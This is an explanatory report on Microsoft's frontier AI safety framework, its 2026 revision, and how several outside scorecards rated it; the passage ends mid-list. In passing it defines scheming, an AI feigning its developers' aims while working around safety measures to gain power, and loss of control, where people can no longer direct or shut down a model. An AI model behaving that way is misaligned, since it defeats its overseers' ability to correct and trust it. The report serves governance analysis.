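# How Outside Assessors Judged Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework

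## What Microsoft's framework says

The *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) is Microsoft's policy for finding and containing dangerous abilities in its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. "Frontier" is the field's word for AI at or near the limit of what current models can do. Microsoft published the policy in February 2025 (version 1) and revised it in February 2026 (the 2026 revision). It covers only threats to national security and large-scale threats to public safety, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the research non-profit METR counted twelve companies with policies of this kind in December 2025.

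Microsoft sells access to other companies' AI models through its cloud platform, Foundry, and also trains its own. One of its own is MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model that entered public preview in August 2026, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Rating organisations, watchdogs and safety researchers have tried to establish how much the framework commits Microsoft to, and their judgements depend on the details of a fairly complicated procedure.

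### The Seoul commitments

Microsoft traces the framework to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit they co-hosted. The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists sixteen signatories, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the voluntary commitments, each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The update notes to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) show that more organisations joined later, and METR counts four of them.

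AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, has the full text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text lists eight commitments under three outcomes: companies manage the risks of their frontier models, they are accountable for doing so, and outsiders can see how they do it. Much of the text is about thresholds. A company has to state the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it chose that point, and give specific examples. It should be possible to check whether a model has crossed the threshold. If one has, the company may continue developing and deploying it only if it judges that safeguards bring the remaining risk back below the threshold. If no safeguard can do this, the company commits not to develop or deploy the model at all. Signatories may change their approach as the science develops,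 provided they publish the change and their reasons.

### How Microsoft describes the policy

Microsoft describes the framework as a monitoring function that tracks new model capabilities someone could misuse. The framework also sets out a process for assessing and reducing the risk so that Microsoft can release the model securely. Microsoft calls this approach integrated, focused, proportional and flexible.

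"Integrated" refers to Microsoft's wider AI governance programme, which applies to every AI model and system it develops or deploys. The programme deals with the many risks that depend on where and how people use a product, and on laws and norms that differ between regions. The framework adds a layer for the most capable models. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a disclosure made under an OECD reporting scheme two months after the company published the framework, describes it alongside other parts of the programme. One of those parts requires extra review for "sensitive uses", which are applications that could affect a person's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. Microsoft has since rebuilt the programme's central rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, and its rules for models now lead product teams to the same expectations as the framework.

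Microsoft uses "focused" to mean that the framework concentrates on capabilities that could emerge in the short to medium term and leaves more speculative ones to research. "Proportional" means that only models showing signs of danger go through the heavier testing, while less capable ones stay under the general programme. "Flexible" means that Microsoft expected to revise the document significantly and designed its processes so that they could include better tests and safeguards as these matured.

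Version 1 of the framework lists three abilities that Microsoft looks for, which it calls tracked capabilities. The first is the ability to give significant help to someone who wants to develop and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The second is the ability to give significant help with highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. The third, advanced autonomy, is the ability to complete expert-level tasks alone, including AI research. Microsoft consulted internal and external experts when it drew up the list, and said it would revisit the list frequently.

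### The first screen

Version 1 of the framework starts with a screen that Microsoft calls the leading indicator assessment. It applies to every model that Microsoft's teams are optimising for "frontier capabilities", roughly performance beyond that of the best existing models, and to any other model that Microsoft expects may have them. If a team begins training a large language model in the hope that it will reason better than anything on the market, that aim is enough to bring the model under version 1.

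Microsoft also screens any model that used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOPs) in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data. A FLOP is one elementary calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion calculations a second without interruption, would need about 116 days to reach the threshold. Microsoft describes the link between pre-training compute and performance as imperfect and says it will revisit the threshold. Training is becoming more efficient, and developers can also improve a model outside pre-training, for example by letting it compute for longer before it answers.

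At this stage nobody asks the model about pathogens or software exploits. The team runs benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, for six general abilities that Microsoft regards as precursors of the dangerous ones:

- general reasoning
- reasoning in science and mathematics
- reasoning over long inputs
- spatial understanding
- planning, autonomous action and the use of tools
- advanced software engineering

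A benchmark must meet three conditions to qualify. The best models must typically score below 70% on it, so that a stronger model can still score noticeably higher. It must measure an advanced ability, such as mathematical reasoning, rather than a commercial application, such as predicting financial markets. It must also have enough questions to average out the random variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. Microsoft considers such general benchmarks the most useful early signal for now, and intends to move towards direct tests of the tracked capabilities as those tests mature.

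The team runs the screen during pre-training, when pre-training ends, and before deployment. If the scores rise sharply, Microsoft can pause, review the model and add safeguards. After deployment, the team repeats the screen at least every six months, because fine-tuning (further training on selected material) or new tools can make a model more capable long after its original training. A model that shows frontier capabilities in any screen moves on to closer testing. Many of Microsoft's models don't reach that stage because the company builds them for speed and efficiency.

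### The closer test and the four risk levels

In the second stage, the deeper capability assessment, evaluators look for the tracked capabilities themselves. They use systematic measurement and adversarial testing, in which people or programs try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model. For each evaluation, they record the capability, the method, the results, how robust the method is and any doubts about its validity. Outside experts take part "as appropriate".

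A model's everyday behaviour may understate its ability, so evaluators also try to draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation. They may fine-tune the model on the capability being tested, write better prompts, connect it to the tools that help it most, or have several AI agents work on the task together. Microsoft says the resources used for elicitation should be extrapolated to those available to the attackers being considered.

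To set the rating, Microsoft combines test results with factors outside the model, such as safeguards in the product and social or institutional conditions that affect whether a harm would occur. It also considers marginal uplift, the help the model gives beyond the tools and information people already have. Those tools include open-weights models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

The outcome is a score of low, medium, high or critical for each tracked capability. Microsoft calls it a pre-mitigation score because it describes the model before the company has added safeguards. Each score is based on a capability threshold, a written description of what a model must be able to do to receive a given level. Microsoft says it defines the thresholds in words rather than numbers because it needs flexibility while the understanding of frontier risk is still at an early stage. The thresholds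 for CBRN weapons are as follows:

| Risk level | What the model does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives no answer to questions about making or delivering such weapons, or gives only information that is already public | Microsoft may deploy it under its general AI rules |
| Medium | Gives some help to an expert (doctoral training in a related field) in developing a known threat | Microsoft may deploy it under its general AI rules |
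| High | Meaningfully helps an expert to develop and deliver a novel threat, or a person of medium skill (for example with a science or engineering education) to develop and deliver a known one | Further review and safeguards |
| Critical | Meaningfully helps an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes it significantly easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known one | Further review and safeguards |

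The rows differ in how much skill the wrongdoer has and whether the weapon is already known. Microsoft wrote comparable scales for the other tracked capabilities. In cyberoperations, a model at the low level can gather public information about security threats but cannot meaningfully plan or carry out an attack. A model at the high level gives meaningful help to someone of low to medium skill who wants to mount a highly disruptive attack, for instance by discovering software flaws nobody has fixed. The autonomy scale runs from basic tasks to fully automating AI research and development.

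Microsoft may release a model with low or medium scores to users, with appropriate safeguards. If a model scores high or critical on any tracked capability, Microsoft must review it further and add safety and security measures before release. Under version 1, the company repeats the deeper assessment at least once every six months.

### Safeguards, re-testing and release

One group of safeguards protects against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced and that make the model work. Every model that enters the first screen already has baseline protection. If evaluators rate the model high for CBRN weapons, Microsoft adds measures meant to hold off most cybercrime groups and insider threats: encryption of the weights, tight limits on who can access them, several layers of control in case one fails, and mock attacks by security specialists. For a critical rating, Microsoft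 promises its highest level of security but acknowledges that the necessary practices need more work. It expects them to include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network that holds the weights.

Other safeguards limit what users can get out of the model. Microsoft gives examples and does not prescribe a fixed set:

- techniques that make the model refuse requests for harmful information
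- documentation that tells customers about its abilities, limits and prohibited uses
- monitoring for abuse, with channels through which employees, customers and outsiders can report problems
- a phased release that starts with a group of trusted users

Microsoft then evaluates the model again with the safeguards in place. The model must score low or medium. If it does not, Microsoft uses the result to guide further safeguards. If Microsoft finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, it commits to pausing development and deployment until its methods are adequate.

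When the scores are low enough, the results from before and after the safeguards were applied go to the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, who make the final decision on release. Microsoft also commits to publishing information about the model's capabilities and limitations, the relevant evaluations and the risk classification. It reserves the right to withhold details that are commercially sensitive or could create a security risk.

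### From version 1 to the 2026 revision

The February 2026 edition of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds a second entry to the change log, which had listed only the first version of February 2025. In the new entry, Microsoft describes a one-year update following the completion of three sets of rules. The first is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which gives developers guidance on their duties under the EU AI Act. The second is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The third is New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

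| Subject | Version 1 (February 2025) | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked capabilities | CBRN weapons, offensive cyberoperations, advanced autonomy | The same, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Models that enter the first screen | Models aimed at or expected to have frontier capabilities, and any above 10^26 FLOPs | Models that fall under frontier AI laws, and models that Microsoft has substantially fine-tuned |
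| Timing of the first screen | During and after pre-training, before deployment, then at least every six months | The same, with an extra run after post-training |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | When the risk profile of a deployed model changes materially |
| Discussion of improvements to the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Publication of revisions | At the time of adoption, where appropriate | Within 30 days of adoption, for all material revisions |

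The log contains a short reason for most of these changes. Microsoft aligned the scope with that of the regulations and the update schedule with its regulatory obligations. It attributes the new frequency of the deeper assessment to "emerging industry standards". Fine-tuning counts as substantial when it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model, whether that model is Microsoft's own or another company's. If Microsoft does not know how much compute was used to train another company's model, it sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOPs.

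Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model in use. Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour at scale. Microsoft has not set risk levels for either and says it is still researching how to test for them. Both versions describe the four risk levels for CBRN weapons, cyberoperations and autonomy in the same way. The additions include a passage on risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a model's ability could lead to a particular harm. Microsoft says it does this for each tracked capability, with advice from outside experts, and uses the results to decide which scenarios to test.

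In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft also cites feedback from people inside and outside the company as a reason for the revision. It writes that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy" and are meant to make its practices more transparent. The report covers events as late as August 2026 and still links to the February 2026 text as the current framework.

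## Who assessed it, and what their scores measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave Microsoft's framework 18%. A few months earlier, AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard of AI companies' safety work, had given Microsoft 3%. Both scales run from 0% to 100%, and Anthropic led on both, with 34% and 27%. The scores differ mostly because the assessors looked at different things. Stelling and colleagues, working at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, read only the published frameworks, while Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, looked for signs of what the companies were doing.

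### Scoring the policy as a document

SaferAI's study covers the twelve companies that had published a framework after the Seoul summit. It first appeared in December 2025, and the team later revised some of the figures. The team scored each framework on 65 criteria and published all 780 scores, each with the passage behind it, the reasoning and a suggested improvement. One researcher first scored three of the four groups of criteria, a second scored the fourth, and two more checked all the scores for consistency between companies.

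The criteria come from a risk-management scheme that three members of the study team had proposed with others earlier in 2025. The scheme adapts practices that industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking have developed over decades. Stelling and colleagues call the criteria an aspirational benchmark, and they expected low scores. They defend the high bar by arguing that regulators, investors and the public may expect an AI company's framework to give the same assurance as a risk-management plan in another dangerous industry.

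The criteria fall into four dimensions, and each dimension counts for a quarter of the total:

- *Risk identification* concerns how a company classifies known risks, searches for unknown ones and does its risk modelling.
- *Risk analysis and evaluation* concerns how much risk the company will accept and how it measures whether it has stayed within that limit.
- *Risk treatment* concerns the safeguards themselves, including the security of model weights, and whether the company keeps checking that they work.
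- *Risk governance* concerns who makes decisions, who can challenge them, who audits the process and what the company tells outsiders.

The second dimension shows how demanding the benchmark is. Ideally, a company would state its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity, such as a chance below 1% per year of economic damage above $500 million. It would then set thresholds in pairs, so that a measurable sign of danger triggers a measurable standard of protection, such as blocking more than 99% of attempts to trick the model past its safeguards. None of the twelve companies states its tolerance in that form, and none scores above 10% for measurable standards of protection against misuse.

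On each criterion, a framework scores 0% if it contains nothing on the subject and 10% for a bare acknowledgement. A partial treatment with few details scores 25%, a structured one with important gaps scores 50%, and a detailed one with minor gaps scores 75%. Comprehensive treatment scores 90%, and exemplary treatment scores 100%.

Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider". When xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several passages of its framework in August 2025, the team lowered xAI's scores on outside testing, escalation and information sharing. Microsoft's promise to involve outside experts in testing "as appropriate" uses the kind of wording that lowers a company's score under this method.

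In an earlier round in 2024, SaferAI counted everything a company published, including research papers and the model cards that accompany new releases. It dropped those for the later study because a framework is a standing commitment, whereas a research paper may describe something the company did once. Anthropic, for instance, described open-ended adversarial testing in a 2022 paper, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell from its framework whether the practice had continued. Large companies also publish far more than small ones, which would have skewed the comparison. The rule puts Microsoft at a disadvantage because its framework is only one layer of a wider AI governance programme, and procedures described in its transparency reports don't count towards its score unless the framework also contains them.

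### Where the 18% comes from

The table compares Microsoft's scores in SaferAI's study with the median, the leading company's scores and the peer ceiling. The team calculated the ceiling by combining the best score any company achieved on each criterion, using the usual weights.

| Dimension | Microsoft | Median | Anthropic | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% | 16% | 26% | 47% |
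| Risk analysis and evaluation | 13% | 17% | 21% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 28% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 25% | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 18% | 34% | 54% |

The four dimensions count equally, so the overall score is their average. Microsoft's scores add up to 73, for an average of 18.25. This ties Microsoft with Amazon for sixth place, at the median.

Microsoft's scores vary widely across the four dimensions. It shares last place on risk identification with Cohere and Naver, yet it comes third on risk treatment, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. It would score 26.5% and rank fourth of the twelve companies if only treatment and governance counted, but would score 10% and rank tenth if only the other two dimensions did. xAI has nearly the opposite profile, with 22% for identification and 5% for treatment, and its overall score is only two points lower than Microsoft's. Weighting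 the dimensions equally is a sensible default, but someone who cares mainly about safeguards would rank these two companies much further apart than their overall scores suggest.

Microsoft scored sixteen points lower than Anthropic. Six of those points come from governance, the largest gap in any dimension, even though governance is one of the two dimensions in which Microsoft beat the median.

Within each dimension, the team weighted the criteria unequally, according to how much it thinks each practice matters for managing risk. With equal weights, each of the 65 criteria would carry about 1.5% of the total. The criterion on describing the governance structure to outsiders carries only about 0.4%, so Microsoft's 90% on it, the highest score among the twelve companies, added less than four tenths of a point to its total. Internal audit carries about 2.5%, so Microsoft's 50% there, also the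 highest score, added about one and a quarter points. Microsoft can therefore score highest on several governance criteria and still have an ordinary total.

The peer ceiling of 54% is three times Microsoft's score. Stelling and colleagues infer from this that stronger commitments are feasible, since some company has already made each of them. They acknowledge a weakness in this inference. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five they regard as leading in model capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Such a company may face less pressure to carry out its commitments, which makes ambitious ones easier to make. Microsoft is also outside the five, so the same caution applies to its high marks.

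All of these scores are for version 1 of Microsoft's framework. Part of Microsoft's 90% for describing its governance is based on reviewing the framework every six months, which the 2026 revision changed to at least every twelve months. Anthropic's 34%, at the top of the table, is also for a superseded document, because the team's assessment period had closed before Anthropic released a new policy in February 2026. In that policy, Anthropic no longer promises to pause even if its competitors do not.

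The 2026 revision would probably gain most on risk identification, where Microsoft did worst. The added passage on risk modelling and the two new tracked capabilities both fall under that dimension, and every four points gained there would raise the total by one. If Microsoft matched Meta's 23% on that dimension, its overall score would rise to about 22%. The longer interval between reviews would lower its score very little, because that criterion carries little weight.

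### Judging the policy against the Seoul promise

Long before SaferAI's study, a watchdog non-profit had judged the framework against the Seoul commitments, which Microsoft had accepted. The Midas Project (2025) announced its Seoul Commitment Tracker on 19 February, nine days after the deadline for companies to publish their policies. The tracker grades the sixteen original signatories on their written policies and, where there is evidence, on how they carried them out. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-, and six companies received an F. According to the announcement, ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment.

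The Midas Project mentions Microsoft once in that announcement, without giving its grade. It found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at all the companies, "including OpenAI and Microsoft". The highest grade in the tracker was B-, so Microsoft's must have been B- or lower.

The complaint has some merit because, under the Seoul text the companies had agreed to, thresholds should be specific enough to check. Stelling and colleagues later reached much the same view of the field using their own criteria, which the companies had never agreed to. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms outsiders could verify.

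METR describes the twelve policies without grading them. It sets out what they have in common, including their approach to evaluations, information security, deployment safeguards and accountability, and is useful for readers who want to compare the wording directly.

### Judging what the company does

Stein-Perlman's scorecard, AI Lab Watch, covers much more than a policy document. The version of 13 July 2025 scores seven companies in seven categories. Stein-Perlman, who chose the categories, says he worries about future AI causing an existential catastrophe. He lists actions companies can take to improve safety, gathers public information on what each company is doing, and weights the categories by their current importance for safety and by how much they reveal about a company.

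| Category | Weight | Microsoft's score | Points added to its total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 1% | 0.27 |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 2% | 0.42 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 15% | 2.10 |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 0% | 0 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 0% | 0 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 0% | 0 |
| Planning | 6% | 1% | 0.06 |

"Scheming" here means that an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while working around safety measures to gain power. The last column adds up to 2.85, which rounds to the published 3%. Nearly three quarters of that comes from safety research, which has little to do with the framework. The score for risk assessment, where Stein-Perlman asks whether companies test how dangerous their models are, is more informative. Microsoft scored only 1% there, although it had by then published a two-stage testing procedure.

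xAI also ended on 3%, but most of its score came from a 28% for sharing information on risks. The equal totals say nothing about whether the two companies have similar strengths.

Microsoft may have scored lower because it mainly distributes other developers' models and so has fewer tests of its own to report. That explanation doesn't apply to Meta, which scored only 5% overall and, like Microsoft, 1% for risk assessment. Much of Microsoft's low score may therefore reflect a strict scoring scale. Even Anthropic, which scored highest overall, got 3% for preparing for extreme security, which means getting ready to protect its models against the most capable state-level attackers.

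Stein-Perlman says the weights and many of the scores are judgement calls, and writes, "I endorse the words more than the numbers." In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, his announcement of the redesigned site, he said he saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it then displayed so many numbers, the answer was that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute.

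Microsoft is missing from another well-known set of grades, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) covers seven companies, the winter edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), covers eight, and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers nine. The Institute gives letter grades in six areas, from current harms to preparation for existential risk. In the latest edition, Anthropic has the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral receive an F.

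The Institute evidently does not require a framework for inclusion in its index, since it grades Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, neither of which had signed the Seoul commitments or published a framework when Stelling and colleagues did their study. Microsoft's absence therefore does not reflect a judgement of its policy. It still leaves a gap in the evidence, because the index would otherwise provide a regular outside assessment of Microsoft.

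### Why the ratings disagree

Microsoft's score is about half of Anthropic's in SaferAI's study and about a ninth of Anthropic's on AI Lab Watch. Part of the difference comes from how each assessment treats information sharing. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft 64% for transparency about evaluation results, largely because it commits to publishing information on each model's capabilities and limitations. AI Lab Watch gave it 0% for sharing information about risks. Both scores can be right, since a company can commit to publishing information before it has published much.

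Security scores follow the same pattern. SaferAI gave Microsoft 49% for its measures against the theft of model weights, more than it gave Anthropic or OpenAI, because Microsoft had tied specific measures to a risk level. Stein-Perlman asked whether companies were preparing to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, and gave Microsoft no points. A written plan to stop most cybercrime groups can score well with SaferAI and still fall far short of Stein-Perlman's standard.

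Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI score Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch puts Google DeepMind far ahead. They attribute the difference to scope, since other assessors also count safety research and model cards, which their study leaves out. Meta's framework has firmer commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's leaves more to discretion. They consider the ratings complementary.

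Scope can't be the whole explanation, though. The Future of Life Institute grades safety frameworks separately, and Google DeepMind leads Meta there too, with a C against a C- in the summer of 2026 and a C+ against a D+ the previous winter. The two groups of assessors read roughly the same kind of document but ranked the companies differently, so their criteria and judgement must account for some of the result. The one-point difference in SaferAI's study is small enough that neither order deserves much confidence.

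### How much weight SaferAI's scores can bear

Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable evaluators could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. On a criterion of average weight, that disagreement would change a company's total by about 0.4 points. Six such disagreements in the same direction would close the gap between Microsoft and xAI, but it would take more than forty to close the gap between Microsoft and Anthropic. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that Microsoft's document is well behind the leaders than it is for any exact place in the middle of the table.

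The team also has a connection to one of the companies it ranked. SaferAI helped G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, and G42 came third with 24%. The team discloses this and publishes its reasoning for every score, so readers can check the G42 results against the text. Some of those results count toward the peer ceiling. For example, G42's 90% for having a dedicated risk committee is the best score on a criterion where most companies received zero.

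A more serious limit is that the criteria measure whether a commitment exists, not whether it is adequate. A company could earn a high mark for clearly defined capability thresholds even if it set them so high that a dangerous model would pass. It could also promise outside audits but choose auditors who lack the expertise or independence to find anything. An assessor would need internal documents and evidence of how well the safeguards work to catch either problem.

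The scores also don't measure whether a company follows its own policy. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. Conversely, a company with careful internal procedures but a thin public document would score too low. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases without independent audits. Stelling and colleagues still judge companies by the document because they chose criteria for practices that they believe a company should describe in public. A low score therefore means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. Microsoft's 18% is such a judgement of version 1, and stronger internal procedures would not change it until Microsoft wrote them into the framework.

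## The link to Microsoft's existing compliance system

Microsoft wrote some of its internal procedures into version 1, and doing so earned it some of its best marks. It makes the framework subject to its general corporate governance procedures, "including independent internal audit and board oversight", under the heading "Oversight and reporting channels". It adds that employees can report concerns about the framework, or about AI governance in general, through existing channels that offer anonymity and protection from retaliation.

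An internal audit department checks whether a company's controls exist and work, and is independent of the managers it checks. Stelling and colleagues value such departments for separating the people who assess a risk from those who decide whether to take it, which makes it harder for commercial pressure to override safety. The table compares Microsoft's scores for these checks with those of the other companies in SaferAI's study.

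| Criterion | Microsoft | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | 50% | 0% | 50% (Microsoft) |
| Describing the governance structure to outsiders | 90% | 50% | 90% (Microsoft) |
| Employees' ability to speak up | 75% | 5% | 90% (Anthropic, G42) |
| External audit | 10% | 10% | 90% (G42) |
| Board committee overseeing risk decisions | 10% | 0% | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) |
| Oversight body outside the board | 0% | 0% | 75% (Anthropic) |

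According to Stelling and colleagues, Microsoft is the only one of the twelve companies to indicate that it already has a procedure for auditing its framework. They also credit it with whistleblowing channels that are already in place. A young AI company has to create an audit department before anyone in it can audit the safety policy, whereas Microsoft can add the policy to the work of a department it already has. For this to be a real advantage, four things have to be true:

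- The audit department, the board's oversight and the reporting channels exist and function.
- They are independent of the people who run the AI programme.
- They cover the framework.
- They can judge the risks of frontier AI, and not only whether staff followed the procedure.

### Existence, independence and coverage

The evidence that the reporting channels exist is detailed but comes from Microsoft itself. Its April 2025 disclosure to the OECD scheme describes several ways for employees to raise concerns, one of them anonymous. For serious enough concerns, specialists assemble a team to find the cause, fix the problem and inform those affected. A later review ranks the remaining repairs by severity and sets a time frame for each. A dedicated team follows the short- and medium-term repairs to completion, and senior executives see the review. Microsoft built this system on a process for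 secure software development that has included a response phase for two decades. However, responding to incidents differs from auditing a safety policy, and the framework describes the audit department only as "independent".

That word means the auditors do not answer to the managers they check, though they still work for Microsoft. The arrangement is nevertheless close to what established standards recommend. In the memo *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five companies' frameworks, including Microsoft's, with international standards for risk management. Under two of these, ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894, top management is accountable for managing risk, and separate bodies are accountable for overseeing how it does so. At Microsoft, executives approve releases while the auditors and board oversee the process. The standards also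 call for enough resources, which most of the frameworks address vaguely or not at all. Three of the memo's 23 authors work at SaferAI, and one of them, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the scoring study, so the two assessments are not fully independent of each other.

Microsoft's wording is clearest on coverage, because it names the framework as something its auditors and board oversee, but it doesn't promise an audit. Microsoft doesn't say how often the auditors will examine the framework, who will receive their findings or whether anyone outside the company will learn of them. A large company's auditors have many other things to examine, and Microsoft's statement would be true even if they had not yet examined the framework.

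### Whether auditors can judge AI risk

The main doubt in SaferAI's study is about what Microsoft's internal auditors would check. Stelling and colleagues distinguish audits of whether staff followed the policy from audits of whether the safeguards work and whether the company assessed the risks correctly. They could not tell whether Microsoft's internal audit goes beyond the first kind, and they suggest that the company clarify this.

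A procedural audit would still be useful. Under version 1, auditors could check that a team ran the first screen before release and repeated it within six months. They could also check that evaluators recorded their methods and doubts, and that the responsible executives received the results. They would find it much harder to decide whether a model's help to a trained chemist amounted to a "meaningful uplift", the phrase on which a high rating depends, because that takes knowledge of both weapons and model testing.

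Microsoft employs people who know how to test models in its AI Red Team, which it set up in 2018 to find security flaws in AI and later extended to other risks. The team works independently of the product teams, but it also carries out the adversarial testing of the company's highest-risk models before release. Auditors who relied on its judgement would be relying on people whose work they were supposed to check, so they would need expertise of their own or from outside.

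Microsoft's 50% for internal audit looks generous. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 only 25% for committing to independent internal audits that verify compliance with its policy, because compliance is not the same as effective control of risk. Microsoft didn't specify what its audits would cover. If its auditors also check only compliance, its commitment is no stronger than G42's and much vaguer. A score of 25% would be easier to defend, and would lower Microsoft's total by about 0.6 points and put it level with G42 and Anthropic on this criterion.

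In the 2026 revision, Microsoft repeats the sentence on audit and board oversight word for word, so the scope is still open. The revision does change how much an auditor could check without special expertise. The trigger for repeating the deeper capability assessment is now a material change in a model's risk profile, which an auditor would find harder to judge than the old six-month deadline. But the numerical limit for substantial fine-tuning and the 30-day deadline for publishing revisions are easy to check.

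### The missing words about the board

In explaining SaferAI's 10% score for board oversight, Stelling and colleagues misquote Microsoft. They write that Microsoft mentions no board committee, but that its corporate governance "could be expected to include the Board". The sentence they quote in support ends with a full stop after "independent internal audit", but Microsoft's original continues "and board oversight". The team therefore did not need to infer that the board was involved.

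The missing words would probably not have raised the score by much. For a high score on this criterion, a company has to name a body at board level, ideally a risk committee. The minimum is a reference to an active role for the board, and it is debatable whether "board oversight" describes one. The scores of other companies help to settle the matter:

- OpenAI received 90%. A committee of its board can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.
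- Naver also received 90%, for giving the final decision to the board or its risk management committee.
- Anthropic received only 25%, although its board approves changes to the policy and receives the reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards.

Microsoft's two words on board oversight could hardly score higher than Anthropic's arrangement. Even a score of 25% would add less than 0.4 points to Microsoft's total, which is less than a stricter score for internal audit would subtract. The team's explanation needs correcting, but the low score is reasonable because Microsoft promises board oversight without naming a committee, saying what information the directors receive, or giving them a stated power to stop a release.

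### Outside auditors

An external audit would answer some of the doubts about the internal one, but Stelling and colleagues found no commitment to an independent outside review in Microsoft's framework. They gave it credit only for a remark about learning from experts in other fields, such as chemistry and measurement science. Microsoft scored 10% on this criterion, as did five other companies, but some competitors promise much more. G42 commits to annual external audits of its compliance with its framework, and Anthropic commits to a third-party review about once a year. OpenAI, which scored 50%, requires outsiders to validate its security controls and stress-test its safeguards, but it doesn't ask them to audit whether it follows the framework as a whole.

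Anthropic limits its outside review to procedure and excludes "substantive outcomes", yet it received 75%. An external auditor can therefore leave outcomes unreviewed just as an internal one can, although it has the advantage of not working for the company.

Stelling and colleagues accept that third-party auditing can hold a company to account even where its public commitments are loose, because the auditor verifies what the company does. This matters particularly for a policy like Microsoft's, which leaves many decisions to the company's own judgement and refers readers to a wider governance system that they cannot inspect. An outside audit would give readers a reason to trust that system without seeing it.

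In the 2026 revision, Microsoft points to a catalogue of its products' certifications, including ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management, ISO 27001 for information security and SOC 2 for service providers' controls. These are real checks on parts of the company, but none was designed to establish whether a model could help someone build a weapon. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation runs its processes as a whole, and Ziosi and colleagues note that risk management is only one component of it. A product could hold all three certifications even if the framework's own tests were poor.

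### Reporting concerns

The 75% for speaking up has firmer support in the text. Microsoft ties its reporting channels to the framework by name and promises anonymity and protection from retaliation. OpenAI, which received 25%, has a whistleblowing policy but, according to Stelling and colleagues, makes no commitment against retaliation. Seven companies scored 10% or less.

The two leaders, Anthropic and G42, are more specific. Anthropic's staff can report a breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees its safety policy. Complaints about that officer can go to members of the board. Anthropic also promises not to let non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, stop anyone raising safety concerns publicly. Microsoft's framework has no equivalent for complaints about the executives who approve its models, and it does not mention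 reports to public authorities. xAI, which also scored 75%, protects employees who warn government agencies of an imminent threat to public safety.

In the view of Ziosi and colleagues, AI companies have gone further on reporting than the general risk-management standards they examined. They name Microsoft among the companies that use their reporting channels for serious incidents as well as for policy breaches. The standards do not explicitly cover this kind of incident reporting, although Ziosi and colleagues consider it essential for frontier AI. This supports relying on an existing compliance system, since Microsoft already had channels that it could extend to a new kind of risk.

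Microsoft strengthened this passage in 2026. In Version 1, it told employees they could report concerns. In the revision, it encourages all of them to do so and says it reinforces the message in an annual company-wide course on business conduct. The course might also improve Microsoft's 10% score for risk culture, where Anthropic earned 50% largely through compulsory security training. But Microsoft describes the channels as "internal" and still offers no route to anyone outside the company.

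### Why mature companies trail

If established corporate governance were enough, Microsoft and Amazon should be near the top for risk governance. They scored 25% and 21%, compared with 49% for Anthropic and 35% for OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- Governing frontier AI may require practices that ordinary corporate governance does not include.
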